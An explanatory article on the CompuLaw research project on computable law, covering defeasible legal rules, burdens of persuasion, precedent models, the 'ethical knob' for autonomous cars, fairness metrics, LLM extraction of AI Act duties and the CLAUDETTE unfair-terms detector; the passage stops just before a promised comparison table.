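# Giovanni Sartor's CompuLaw project: computable law and AI compliance

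## What is CompuLaw, and why does it want law that machines can apply?

CompuLaw, short for "Computable Law", was a European research project on how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can follow the law and how people can check that they do. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor led it at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate institution outside Florence. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, funded the project. Computable law is law represented, at least in part, in a form that a computer can process and apply. A speed limit is easy to represent this way because a program only has to compare two numbers. Vague duties, such as driving with reasonable care, are harder to represent, and much of the project's interest lies in how far a machine can apply them.

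Sartor had worked on the problem for three decades before the grant. His 1987 doctoral thesis was about how to represent knowledge in legal applications of AI, according to the University of Bologna's staff page *Giovanni Sartor*. He later wrote books on logical models of legal argument (1996) and on legal reasoning (2005). His field, legal informatics, covers both the use of computers in law and the law that governs computers, and he has worked on both. Between 2010 and 2016, for instance, he coordinated research on liability for automated systems in air traffic management. The project's board also had a mix of expertise. The University of Bologna's *Board* lists Henry Prakken, who builds computational models of argument, and Marco Lippi and Paolo Torroni, who work on software that analyses text.

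The grant came from the ERC's 2018 call for Advanced Grants, which fund researchers with an established record. The French research organisation CNRS reported in *ERC grants* (2019) that the ERC announced 222 of these grants on 28 March 2019, each for five years and at most €2.5 million. CompuLaw's grant was €2,273,550, according to *Computable Law*, a page on Opendata, web and dolomites, a private website that copies EU data.

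Many descriptions call CompuLaw an EUI project, and the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2018 List of Principal Investigators* (2019) names the EUI as host at the time of application. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, now lists a host in Bologna. The coordinating role must have moved after the application, but neither institution appears to have published the reasons. The EUI still had the larger share of the funding, €1,274,200 against Bologna's €999,350. It supplied expertise in law, economics and regulation, while the University of Bologna supplied legal informatics, logic and computer science.

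Sources also disagree on when the project ended. The EUI's biography page, *Giovanni Sartor*, gives a term of 1 November 2019 to 31 October 2024. APICe, a research site at Bologna, gives an end date of 31 October 2025, and the EUI's *CompuLaw Final Conference* announced a closing event in July 2025 after "six years" of research. A one-year extension would explain the difference, though the ERC does not appear to have announced one.

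### The argument for computable law

Sartor calls the world that people now share with autonomous software the "hybrid infosphere". The case for putting law inside that software, as the project's latest progress report on CORDIS, *Computable Law*, presents it, goes roughly like this:

1. Computational systems work at such a scale and speed, in so many places and with so much autonomy, that people cannot monitor them directly or anticipate everything illegal they may do.
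2. Unless these systems comply with legal norms and respect rights, people will face surveillance, manipulation, discrimination and decisions over which they have no control.
3. The law can keep these systems under its rule only if it becomes an "internal component" of their workings, as well as a constraint from outside.
4. Legal norms, values and principles must therefore be mapped onto, and "partially translated" into, representations that the systems themselves process.

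The opening premise is hard to dispute, but the third step needs more support. If people cannot monitor the machines, machines must do some of the monitoring, but it does not follow that the monitored machines must contain the law. A regulator could use its own software to check a company's contracts without changing the company's systems. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (2024), a proposal from outside the project, distinguishes the two options: lawmakers can constrain developers, users and data, or engineers can write existing rules into the software that acts, such as limits on where a drone may fly.

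CompuLaw pursued both. Its stated aims include helping individuals and civil society check AI systems with AI tools of their own. "Computable law" in Sartor's project therefore covers law built into the system that acts and law built into a system that checks it, and an argument for one doesn't automatically support the other.

The case for building law into machines is strongest where no person is present at the moment of decision. Galileo Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) make this point about self-driving cars in *Mind the Gaps*. (Galileo Sartor, of Swansea University, is not Giovanni Sartor; the paper is one of CompuLaw's publications.) A human driver can decide in the moment whether to break a rule, perhaps because an exception applies or perhaps because the fine seems worth it. For a driverless car, the people who build it have to set a general policy in advance. Galileo Sartor and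 his colleagues also argue that, at the highest levels of automation, liability falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers, who therefore have an interest in knowing which rules the car applies.

The word "partially", which was already in the grant proposal, means that some of the law will stay in ordinary language for people to interpret. The project's plan, the University of Bologna's *Project Articulation*, therefore combines norms for human behaviour, requirements for those who design and deploy systems, and norms addressed to the systems themselves, which are the only ones that have to run as code.

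Even a single rule can be easy to translate in one part and hard in another. Rule 171 of the British Highway Code tells drivers to stop behind the line at a junction with a stop sign, and then to wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The stop is easy to encode. For the gap, a programmer has to choose a distance or a time that the text does not give, and so does a little of the work of a legislator or a judge. A system can therefore obey every rule in its program and still break the law, either because the programmer chose badly or because the program omits the relevant duty. The plan depends heavily on the methods it promises "to check the correctness of the translation". The University of Bologna's *ERC CompuLaw Final Conference*, on the project's closing event, still raises the question of whether code can fully capture legal reasoning.

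### Hand-written rules and machine learning

CompuLaw used both of the main ways to get law into a machine. COHUBICOL, another ERC project on the subject, calls them code-driven and data-driven law in its *Goals and objectives*.

In the code-driven approach, a person reads the law and writes it out as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". Programmers often use Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and such rules, and the computer works out what they imply. The main advantage is that the program can show which rules led to its answer, but writing the rules takes a lot of work. For *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022), researchers outside CompuLaw went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and produced 313 rules in Prolog. The numbers differ because some provisions needed splitting and others, such as the one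 on tinted windows, made no sense for a car without a driver.

Tax software is the clearest success of this approach, according to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its inputs are mostly numbers, its legal reasoning is mostly arithmetic, and the facts are already in digital form. Illegal outcomes still occur, usually because someone has manipulated how real events are translated into accounting categories. This is also relevant to the word "partially", because a program can apply a rule correctly to a false description of the facts.

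Machine learning, the data-driven approach, uses no written rule. Lawyers label many examples, such as contract clauses, by whether they look unfair, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match theirs. It can then classify unlabelled clauses. This approach suits standards that lawyers find easier to recognise than to define. But the program contains no rule that a lawyer could read and correct, and it may fail on clauses unlike its training examples.

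The division is less sharp than it was when Sartor applied for the grant, because large language models (LLMs), which learn from text, can now draft the rules. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), an LLM turns traffic rules into Prolog. One version gives it 19 worked examples to imitate, and another has it reason through four prescribed stages. The learned system thus writes explicit rules that a person can inspect. This could greatly reduce the labour, though it leaves open who decides what a safe gap is.

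### What the project promised and what it reported

CompuLaw had three subprojects. Francesca Lagioia coordinated the legal subproject, which covered how AI systems affect rights and interests, who is responsible for those systems, and how far the law prevents or remedies harm. Its case studies were autonomous transport and e-commerce. Roberta Calegari coordinated the work on computational methods, which was to produce formal models of rules, principles and cases, and to study how a system might learn compliance from past cases and data. Giuseppe Contissa's subproject was to combine the results into an integrated framework, with a toolkit of methods and a set of guidelines. The first two subprojects were scheduled for four years, and Contissa's was to run to the end of the fifth.

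The project's most ambitious promise was to build prototype "autonomous legal agents", programs that take legal norms into account when choosing what to do. The researchers planned to start from the belief–desire–intention model, a standard architecture in which a program stores information about its surroundings, its goals and the plans it has adopted. They would then add norms, legitimacy and trust. CORDIS lists autonomous vehicles and consumer markets as the domains for the prototypes.

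The latest progress report covers November 2022 to April 2024, and no final report appears to have followed. By then the legal subproject had worked on fundamental rights, data protection, consumer protection and discrimination, and on responsibility where AI supports human decisions in health care and consumer markets. The methods subproject had worked on logics for norms and burdens of proof, on legal interpretation, and on machine learning, both to find unfair contract terms and to model the ethical behaviour of vehicles. The integrated framework had progressed least. Six months before the project's original end date, its tasks had only been "initiated", according to CORDIS. These tasks were to build a prototype online system for legal argumentation, test learning algorithms on legal material, and further develop CLAUDETTE, a family of tools older than CompuLaw that flag suspect terms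 in online contracts and privacy policies. The autonomous legal agents were still described as future work.

Work continued after that report, and CORDIS lists project publications up to 2026. One of them describes a simulation that comes close to the promised vehicle. Galileo Sartor and colleagues simulated cars moving around three roads with two intersections, one with a traffic light and the other with stop signs. Before entering a junction, a car queries a Prolog program to check whether it may proceed. The program contains Highway Code rules 170 to 183, which the researchers first wrote in Logical English, a restricted form of English that converts directly into Prolog. Agents called monitors record possible violations, and agents called validators determine whether a violation is punishable or falls under an exception. The cars can still drive and avoid one another with the legal rules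 switched off, so the researchers can see what difference the rules make.

This demonstrates, on a small scale, that a readable text, a program and a vehicle's behaviour can share one set of rules. The demonstration covers fourteen rules, the cars turn at random because they plan no route, and the researchers assume that every sensor reading is correct. That assumption removes much of the difficulty of a real street, where the car must first recognise the stop sign. The researchers also expect to need additional common-sense rules to handle the Highway Code's vaguer instructions, such as to take extra care.

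CLAUDETTE, the most developed result on the consumer side, inspects documents written by companies. Unlike the promised agents, it leaves any action to people.

### Three EU laws and three measures

Much of the project's legal work concerns three EU laws. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between them to the consumer's detriment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since May 2018, governs the handling of information about identifiable people. An organisation must have a legal ground for using such data, tell people what it does with their data, and respect rights such as access and erasure. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, imposes duties such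 as documentation and human oversight on high-risk systems, and requires transparency about certain others, such as chatbots.

According to the University of Bologna's *Projects*, CLAUDETTE tests contracts and privacy policies against the unfair-terms rules and the GDPR. "Good faith" and "significant imbalance" are hard to write as if–then rules, so its developers relied largely on machine learning, which means the system's performance has to be measured.

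Suppose a contract has 200 clauses, and lawyers have marked 20 as potentially unfair. A tool flags 25 clauses, including 15 of the lawyers' 20.

- Precision is the share of flagged clauses that are correct: 15 of 25, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of potentially unfair clauses that the tool finds: 15 of 20, or 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

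The percentage of correct answers would be misleading here. The tool is right about 185 of the 200 clauses, or 92.5 per cent, but a tool that flagged nothing would still score 90 per cent, because 180 of the clauses are harmless. Its F1 score would be zero, because its recall is zero.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the user. A consumer organisation whose lawyers read every flagged clause can tolerate false alarms and will care more about recall. An authority that wanted to send warnings automatically would need high precision. All three figures measure agreement with the people who marked the clauses. If those people misjudged what a court would hold unfair, a tool could score perfectly by repeating their mistakes.

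## How can legal norms and values be represented in a machine?

Most legal rules have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too. Classical logic is poorly suited to this because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added, whereas in law a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was correct before. CompuLaw's researchers therefore worked with defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats them.

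### Article 22 as a set of rules

Suppose that a bank's software refuses someone a loan and no employee looks at the application. Article 22 of the GDPR bars decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person's explicit consent lifts the bar, but the bank must then offer safeguards, including human review and a chance to contest the decision. Under Article 7 the bank, as the "controller" of the data, must also be able to demonstrate the consent. (Article 22 has two further exceptions, for decisions that a contract requires or a statute authorises, which this example leaves out.)

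Calegari, Riveret and Sartor (2021), in *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation*, give a method for writing such provisions down, which they illustrate with a case of medical malpractice. Applied to Article 22, it yields:

```
r1: solely automated, significant effect  =>  barred
r2: explicit consent                      =>  not barred
r3: safeguards missing                    =>  r2 does not apply

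Priority: r2 is stronger than r1
Burden of persuasion: explicit consent
```

Rules r1 and r2 have contradictory conclusions, so the program needs the priority to choose between them. Rule r3 reaches no conclusion about the loan and only stops r2 from applying. The program builds arguments from the rules and the facts, and labels each one accepted, rejected or undecided. It accepts an argument once it has rejected every argument that defeats it, rejects an argument if it has accepted one that defeats it, and leaves the rest undecided.

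| Facts in the program | Argument from consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated refusal, significant effect | None | Barred |
| The same, plus evidence of consent | Accepted | Not barred |
| The same, plus missing safeguards | Rejected | Barred |
| Safeguards in place, evidence on consent evenly balanced, no burden of persuasion | Undecided | Undecided |
| The same, with the burden on the bank | Rejected | Barred |
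| The same, but with stronger evidence for consent | Accepted | Not barred |

When the safeguards turn out to be missing, rule r3 removes the only argument against the bar, so the bar applies again without any new argument for it.

The evidence is evenly balanced if the bank has a log entry showing a ticked box and the customer credibly denies having ticked it. Each argument defeats the other, so the program can accept neither. This leaves the exception undecided, and therefore the bar as well. A court must still reach a decision, and the burden of persuasion determines which party loses an issue that the arguments leave undecided. In the 2021 model, an argument that carries the burden defeats its opposite only if it is strictly stronger, while an argument without the burden needs only to be no weaker. The bank has the burden here, so the customer's denial defeats the log entry but not the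 reverse, and the bank loses.

Lawyers distinguish the burden of persuasion from the burden of production, which is the duty to bring some evidence. The two can fall on different parties. Calegari and colleagues describe a woman who intentionally shoots an intruder and says he was threatening her with a gun. She has to produce some evidence of self-defence, but the prosecution has to persuade the court of murder. If it remains uncertain whether he threatened her, the court must acquit.

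### From a logic of dialogue to Arg2P

Prakken and Sartor developed the basis of this method in the 1990s. In their logic, a proof is a dialogue in which a proponent puts forward an argument and an opponent attacks it. The proponent succeeds by leaving the opponent without a move, whatever the opponent tries. Priorities between rules are also derived from defeasible rules, so the parties can argue about which rule prevails, as lawyers do when they debate whether a later statute overrides an earlier one.

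In 2010 Prakken and Sartor added burdens of persuasion, so that a claim that carries the burden fails unless it strictly prevails over the arguments against it. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) also required every step leading to the claim to be free of unresolved doubt. A prosecutor who relies on a witness of doubtful reliability has not met the burden, even if nobody disputes the final inference from the testimony. Calegari and Sartor's program first labels all arguments without regard to burdens, then revises the undecided ones. In the shooting case, it accepts that the woman acted in self-defence. The 2021 version, which builds the burden into the definition of defeat, rejects the murder charge and leaves self-defence undecided. Both lead to acquittal, but the later result seems closer to what the evidence supports.

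A burden may also depend on the facts. Under European anti-discrimination law, if a woman shows signs that her employer passed her over because of her sex, the burden shifts to the employer. *Burden of Persuasion* (Pisano, Calegari and colleagues, 2023) handles this with a rule whose conclusion is a burden: if there are signs of discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The program then reasons on two levels, about the case and about who has to prove what. Searching every possible outcome soon becomes slow, so the researchers' faster version evaluates the ordinary arguments once and then adds an attack on each burdened argument that has failed. A rule of this kind would also suit Article 22, where the bank's burden arises only if the bank relies on consent.

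This work produced the software Arg2P. According to APICe's *Arg2P Home*, it runs on tuProlog, a version of Prolog, and handles both priorities and burdens of persuasion. In *Arg2P*, Calegari, Pisano and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a scenario about autonomous vehicles. In *Explainability through argumentation in logic programming*, Billi, Calegari and colleagues use it to explain the conclusions of the rules in CrossJustice, a legal information project.

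### Precedent as classification

Rules cover only part of the law, since courts also use past cases to decide new ones. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022), which Sartor co-wrote, treats a body of precedent as a classifier, a function that takes the facts of a case and returns the winning side. The paper describes each case by its "factors", facts that favour one side.

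In one example, a company sues over the misuse of a trade secret. Two factors favour the company: the defendant obtained the secret by deceiving it, and it had taken security measures. Two favour the defendant: the information was available elsewhere, and the company had disclosed it to outsiders. The company won, and the court gave the deception as its reason. The precedent establishes that deception outweighs availability and disclosure together. If a new case has the same deception but no disclosure to outsiders, the company must win again, because its side is just as strong and the defendant's is weaker. In another case, a defendant bribed an employee to get a secret that anyone could have reverse-engineered. The precedent does not compare those factors, so a court may decide either way, and the classifier returns a question mark.

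Six factors give 64 possible combinations. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier covers all the combinations, reproduces the precedents and respects the principle just used. Under that principle, a side that wins must still win if it gains factors or its opponent loses some. A program can therefore check whether a proposed decision would contradict earlier ones.

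It also lets lawyers borrow methods that computer scientists use to explain classifiers. One kind of explanation gives a minimal set of facts that guarantees the outcome, and another gives a minimal change that would have reversed it. In a second precedent, the defendant bribed an employee, the facts in the defendant's favour were the same, and the defendant won. Adding deception would have changed the winner, so the absence of deception helps to explain the result.

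The model captures only arguments of the form "this case is at least as strong as that one". Most hard cases depend on looser analogies, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. A person must also decide which facts count as factors and which side each one favours. A follow-up, *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), adds time and jurisdiction, which matter because a later or higher court can set a precedent aside.

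### Values as weights and thresholds

Some choices depend less on a rule than on how much weight to give competing interests. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor considered an extreme case in which an automated car cannot avoid a crash and must put either its passenger or someone else at risk. They proposed a dial that lets the passenger choose in advance between altruism, impartiality and egoism. The manufacturer would have to provide the dial and make the car follow the passenger's setting.

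Suppose that going straight carries a 50 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, and swerving a 40 per cent chance of killing the passenger. An impartial car swerves. If the dial is set so that the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much, the weighted risk of swerving becomes 60 per cent and the car goes straight. The dial is legally attractive because it returns the choice to someone in roughly the position of a human driver, whom the law may excuse for saving their own life in an emergency. A manufacturer who makes the same choice for thousands of strangers, long before any emergency, has a weaker claim to that excuse.

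If passengers choose their car's ethical setting, they may all choose egoism. According to *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 that people favour minimising deaths in the abstract but resist it when they or their families are in the car. In *A Genetic Approach to the Ethical Knob* (2020), Iacca, Lagioia, Loreggia and Sartor explored a knob that learns its setting. A genetic algorithm tests many candidate decision-makers in simulated dilemmas, keeps those that score best and varies them over successive generations. The passenger no longer has to decide, but someone still has to define the score. Rewarding the passenger's survival will favour egoistic cars, while a heavy penalty for killing pedestrians will favour less egoistic ones. *The Ethical Decision Head*, which comes from outside CompuLaw, proposes learning a vehicle's ethics from human preferences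 instead, but the system's designers still had to choose the utilitarian and Kantian frameworks within which it learns.

Fairness between groups raises a similar problem, which Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor studied in *Algorithmic Fairness through Group Parities? The Case of COMPAS-SAPMOC* (2022). American courts use the COMPAS program to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and SAPMOC is the researchers' radically simplified model of it. They asked whether such a system should satisfy statistical parity, meaning that it puts the same share of each group in the high-risk class.

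The following invented figures illustrate the mechanism. The program flags everyone with an earlier conviction. In both groups, 70 per cent of people with an earlier conviction reoffend, as do 30 per cent of those without one. The groups differ only in how many people have an earlier conviction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged (earlier conviction) | 600 | 300 |
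| Correct predictions | 70% | 70% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| Flagged among those who do not reoffend | 39% | 16% |

The program is equally accurate for both groups, but it flags twice as many people in group A as in group B, and people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. To flag as many people in group B, it would have to flag 300 people who have no conviction, of whom 210 would not reoffend.

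Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor conclude that a failure of statistical parity does not by itself show that a predictor is defective, because it can result from different base rates. They separate three steps: scoring a person, classifying the score and deciding what to do. A public authority may have good reasons to use different thresholds for different groups, but they consider this a political choice that accountable people should make openly at the later steps. The arithmetic is convincing, but the argument relies on the recorded base rates being true. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will exaggerate that group's reoffending, and a program can look equally accurate for each group while reproducing the bias.

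### Extracting duties from the AI Act

All these methods need someone to write the rules, and the AI Act contains hundreds of duties. Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*, a CompuLaw-funded study whose authors include Contissa and Galileo Sartor, tested whether an LLM could do the first part of the work. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. A keyword search finds sentences with words such as "shall" and "must".
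2. The LLM, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, separates real duties from definitions, permissions and sentences that create institutions.
3. For each duty, the LLM identifies who must do what, to what, for whose benefit, under which conditions and to what standard. It also records whether each answer comes from the sentence, its context, a cited provision or the model's own background knowledge.
4. A program links the results in a knowledge graph, a network in which a user can look up, for example, every duty that a provider owes to an authority.

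The LLM classified 603 of the 729 candidate sentences as obligations, 31 as prohibitions and 74 as "constitutive" statements, which create a legal status or body. The European Commission has the most duties (146 by the paper's detailed count), followed by providers of AI systems with 93.

Four doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, all legal experts, checked a random sample of 60 sentences. Two students judged each sentence, and the postdoctoral researcher resolved disagreements. The LLM gave the right classification in 93 per cent of cases. It correctly identified the type of duty, the person bound and the required action more than 99 per cent of the time, but it correctly identified the target of the duty, such as a document or a system, only 89 per cent of the time.

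The 93 per cent is less impressive than it looks. It measures accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls it precision, and neither precision nor recall can be calculated from the experts' right-or-wrong verdicts. If the sample resembled the whole, a program that labelled every sentence an obligation would have scored about 83 per cent. With only 60 sentences in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 97 per cent. The test also did not measure how many duties the keyword search missed, although spot checks against the French and German texts found no substantial gaps.

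The experts often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, they scored only 0.29 on classifying sentences. Galli and colleagues infer that the task is subjective. They also read the slightly negative scores for some elements as systematic disagreement, but that is doubtful, because a single stray vote is enough to push this measure to zero or below when experts mark nearly every answer correct.

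The results contain some errors. The list of the most frequent duties includes twelve instances of "shall not apply", a phrase that normally limits a rule's scope and imposes no duty. The text also reports 88 duties to inform, while the accompanying table has 44. More importantly for computable law, the graph does not determine which rule prevails. The pipeline treats exceptions as conditions of a single duty, and Galli and colleagues acknowledge that this misses exceptions that arise from other provisions. The pipeline produces an index of the Act, which a lawyer would still have to turn into rules like those for Article 22.

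### Does code take away the chance to disagree?

Mireille Hildebrandt, the legal scholar who led COHUBICOL, has made the most far-reaching objection to code-driven law. The computer scientist Giovanni Sileno (2024) summarizes her objection in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* before replying to it. People can dispute a legal decision because legal texts use open concepts, such as reasonableness and good faith, that they can interpret differently. A legislature enacts the text, an official applies it, and a court may later find that the official misread it. A programmer has to choose one reading in advance, and the program then applies it to everyone. Code-driven law would, in Hildebrandt's words, "fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke", which might provide certainty but not justice. COHUBICOL treated it as an open question whether the output of such systems should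 count as law, according to CORDIS's *Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law*.

The Article 22 example gives the objection some support. The GDPR requires safeguards where a bank relies on consent, but it does not specify what happens to the exception if they are missing. Consent may no longer lift the bar, or it may still do so while the bank commits a separate breach. Rule r3 encodes the first reading without comment. The encoding also determines the outcome when the file contains nothing about safeguards. In that case r3 never applies and the bank wins, but the bank would lose if the programmer had made safeguards a condition of r2.

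Defeasible logic can handle part of this because it allows arguments about the rules themselves, so code need not fix a single interpretation. A programmer can add one rule under which r3 applies, based on the purpose of Article 22, and another under which it does not, based on the article's wording. If neither has priority, the program returns "undecided" and shows both lines of reasoning.

Still, the program can only weigh readings that someone has entered, whereas a lawyer in court can propose one nobody had thought of. Burdens of persuasion do not help here either, since they settle doubts about facts, and courts do not normally ask a party to prove what a statute means. The program also takes its facts as given. Much of a real dispute would be about whether a decision is still "solely automated" if a clerk approves each of the software's refusals after a four-second glance, and that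 has to be settled before r1 runs.

CompuLaw's other answer, partial translation, leaves such questions to people. This is sensible, but deciding which parts to translate already requires interpretation, and someone has to check the result, which is difficult when lawyers cannot read the code. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles shows that a one-sentence rule about who must leave a room takes eight variables in a logic that other researchers have used for the GDPR, and remarks that "no lawyer will ever write it". Wiles also had GPT-4 translate four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong norm, and two of those put the duty on the wrong people. GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rate means little today, but such mistakes are hard to notice in any model's output.

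Sileno accepts that nobody can ever be sure of a formalisation and concludes that designers should expect errors and build in ways to appeal against a program's decision and to overrule its rules. This proposal answers Hildebrandt's objection better than any refinement of the logic. Such safeguards matter most where the program itself acts, by refusing a loan or stopping a car. If a program only flags a possible breach, a person with enough time and confidence can still disagree. But appeals require someone with the authority to change the rules, and a logic that derives conclusions from r1, r2 and r3 cannot determine whether that should be the bank, a regulator or a court.

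## How well does CLAUDETTE detect unfair terms and deficient privacy policies?

Sartor and the other CLAUDETTE researchers published their first results in 2017, two years before CompuLaw began. CompuLaw later funded part of the tool's development. The CLAUDETTE website describes a predecessor, uTerms, which searched contracts with a hand-written grammar instead of machine learning.

CLAUDETTE only finds suspect clauses, which is one step in a lawyer's preparation of a challenge to unfair terms. The other steps, according to Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) in *CLAUDETTE*, are choosing the contracts, assessing the suspect clauses legally and drafting the case. Consumer organisations in every EU country can bring such a challenge without waiting for a customer to sue.

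### What counts as potentially unfair

Legal experts marked eight types of clause in online terms of service and graded each clause as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair.

| Type of clause | How the experts graded it |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction (which courts hear disputes) | Fair if consumers can sue at home, clearly unfair if they must go elsewhere |
| Choice of law | Fair if it is the law of the consumer's country, otherwise potentially unfair |
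| Limitation of liability | Potentially unfair for broad losses such as lost data, clearly unfair for physical injury or gross negligence |
| Unilateral change of the contract or service | Always potentially unfair |
| Unilateral termination | Potentially unfair if the clause gives reasons, clearly unfair if the company needs none |
| Removal of the user's content | Graded like termination |
| Arbitration before any court case | Potentially unfair, or clearly unfair if held abroad or not based on law |
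| Acceptance of the contract by merely using the service | Always potentially unfair |

For training and testing, the researchers merged the two unfair grades, so CLAUDETTE flags clauses as "potentially unfair" without grading how unfair they are. They say "potentially" partly because only a competent court can settle whether a clause is unfair, and the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on several of these types. Fairness can also depend on circumstances outside the clause. For example, a provider's right to end the contract at will may be harmless in a free service, but not where the customer would lose apps they had paid for.

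Whether a sentence is unfair can depend on the one after it. Dropbox's terms sent all disputes to courts in San Francisco, which the experts marked as clearly unfair. The next sentence exempted people in places, such as EU countries, whose laws let consumers sue at home, and the experts marked that as clearly fair. A lawyer reading both might conclude that the terms don't disadvantage a customer in Germany. But most versions of CLAUDETTE classify each sentence separately, and the test counts a flag on the San Francisco sentence as correct. Some of the detections counted as correct may therefore be false alarms in law.

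### The test on 50 contracts

Lippi and colleagues collected the terms of 50 services, including Amazon, Facebook and Netflix. These contained 12,011 sentences, of which 1,032 had a potentially unfair clause. Discarding fragments shorter than five words left 9,414 sentences, 11 per cent of them unfair. They then trained the system on 49 contracts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every contract. Holding out whole contracts matters because companies reuse their own phrasing, so training on half of a contract would make the other half easier to classify.

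The best system combined five programs and flagged a sentence if at least three of them classified it as unfair. Its precision was 0.828, its recall 0.798 and its F1 0.806, each averaged over the contracts. Flagging every sentence would have given an F1 of 0.217. In a contract of 200 sentences, 22 of them unfair, the system would find about 18, miss 4 and wrongly flag 4 others. A lawyer would read the 22 flagged sentences instead of all 200, but would not know about the 4 that the system missed.

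Simple programs did best. A support vector machine, which adds up learned weights for words and short phrases, beat the neural networks of the time, perhaps because 50 contracts were too few to train them. Phrases such as "sole discretion" and "any time" were among the strongest signals. The free web version uses eight support vector machines, one for each type of clause, because they run faster than the full combination. Their F1 was slightly lower, at 0.784.

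More data improved detection. The researchers' 2017 system, which used only 20 contracts, had a recall of 72 per cent and a precision of 62 per cent.

### Explanations, markets and languages

A flag is more useful if it comes with a reason. In 2020 Liepiņa, Ruggeri and colleagues added explanations for five types of clause, using a memory network, which is a neural network that consults stored texts. Here the texts are legal rationales, in which lawyers briefly explain why a certain kind of clause is unfair. The network compares the clause with the rationales and uses the closest ones to classify it, so it can show them to the user. Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues found in *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks* (2021) that the rationales also made the classifications more accurate. A lawyer can check a rationale quickly, but even a fitting one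 does not prove that the network flagged the clause for that reason.

By 2021 the researchers had enlarged the corpus to 142 contracts and were testing whether the tool worked across markets. The larger corpus also includes a ninth type of clause, which makes the privacy policy part of the contract. *AI in search of unfairness* (Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues, 2022), which received CompuLaw funding, then used the tool to compare the practices of online sellers in different markets.

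The original method worked less well on the wider range of contracts. In *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine like CLAUDETTE's on 85 of the contracts and tested it on 22 others. Its average recall across the categories was only 52 per cent. The task was harder than the original one, because the program also had to name the type of clause, but a version of BERT trained on legal texts reached 76 per cent on the same test. BERT is a 2018 language model, far smaller than today's LLMs, that researchers adapt to a task by training it on labelled examples.

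Consumer authorities mostly work in their own languages, but CLAUDETTE was trained on English text. In *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*, Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues (2024) annotated 50 contracts in English, German, Italian and Polish, and compared four ways of extending the tool to other languages. The table gives the F1 scores when Google Translate was used for translation.

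| Method | German | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers annotate contracts in the new language | 0.638 | 0.621 | 0.630 |
| A program copies the English annotations to the matching sentences | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.619 |
| Translate the English training contracts | 0.620 | 0.612 | 0.608 |
| Translate the new contract into English and use the English tool | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

The cheapest method, translating the contract that needs checking, did at least as well as a costly new set of annotations. But it depends on good translation. With an older translation program, the German score fell to 0.538. All these scores are well below 0.806, but Galassi and colleagues deliberately used a single, simple classifier and a different set of contracts, so the gap does not show how much translation lowers the score.

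Translating the German contract is also safer than checking the English version instead, because the two may differ. For example, Spotify's English terms made the privacy policy part of the agreement, but the corresponding German sentence left it out.

The classifier sometimes wrongly flagged clauses allowing users to delete their own content "at any time", because that phrase usually appears where the company reserves such a right for itself and the classifier had not taken account of who held the right.

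### Do LLMs do better?

LLMs did poorly in early tests, although they should be better at telling who may delete what and need no labelled contracts. UNFAIR-ToS, part of a widely used set of legal tests for language models, is built on CLAUDETTE's original 50 contracts. Panarelli and colleagues report that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had a macro-F1 of 22 per cent on it without examples and 33 per cent with a few. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, so rare types of clause count as much as common ones.) Models trained on the labelled contracts reached 83 per cent.

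Newer models found most of the unfair clauses but also flagged far too many fair ones. In *Text to Trust* (2025), Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues gave five OpenAI models a short list of unfair practices and asked them to classify clauses from CLAUDETTE's data. Recall was 89 to 92 per cent, but precision was only 29 to 43 per cent.

Juttu and colleagues also trained BERT on the data and report an F1 of 89 per cent, against 58 per cent for the best LLM. The comparison is misleading. The reported accuracy figures are only possible if about half the clauses in BERT's test were unfair, compared with about 11 per cent in the LLMs' test, as in a real contract. A smaller share of harmless clauses gives a program fewer chances to raise false alarms. If BERT flagged harmless clauses at the same rate in a real contract, its F1 would be about 63 per cent, not far above the best LLM's.

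The next table applies each system's error rates to the contract with 200 sentences, 22 of them unfair.

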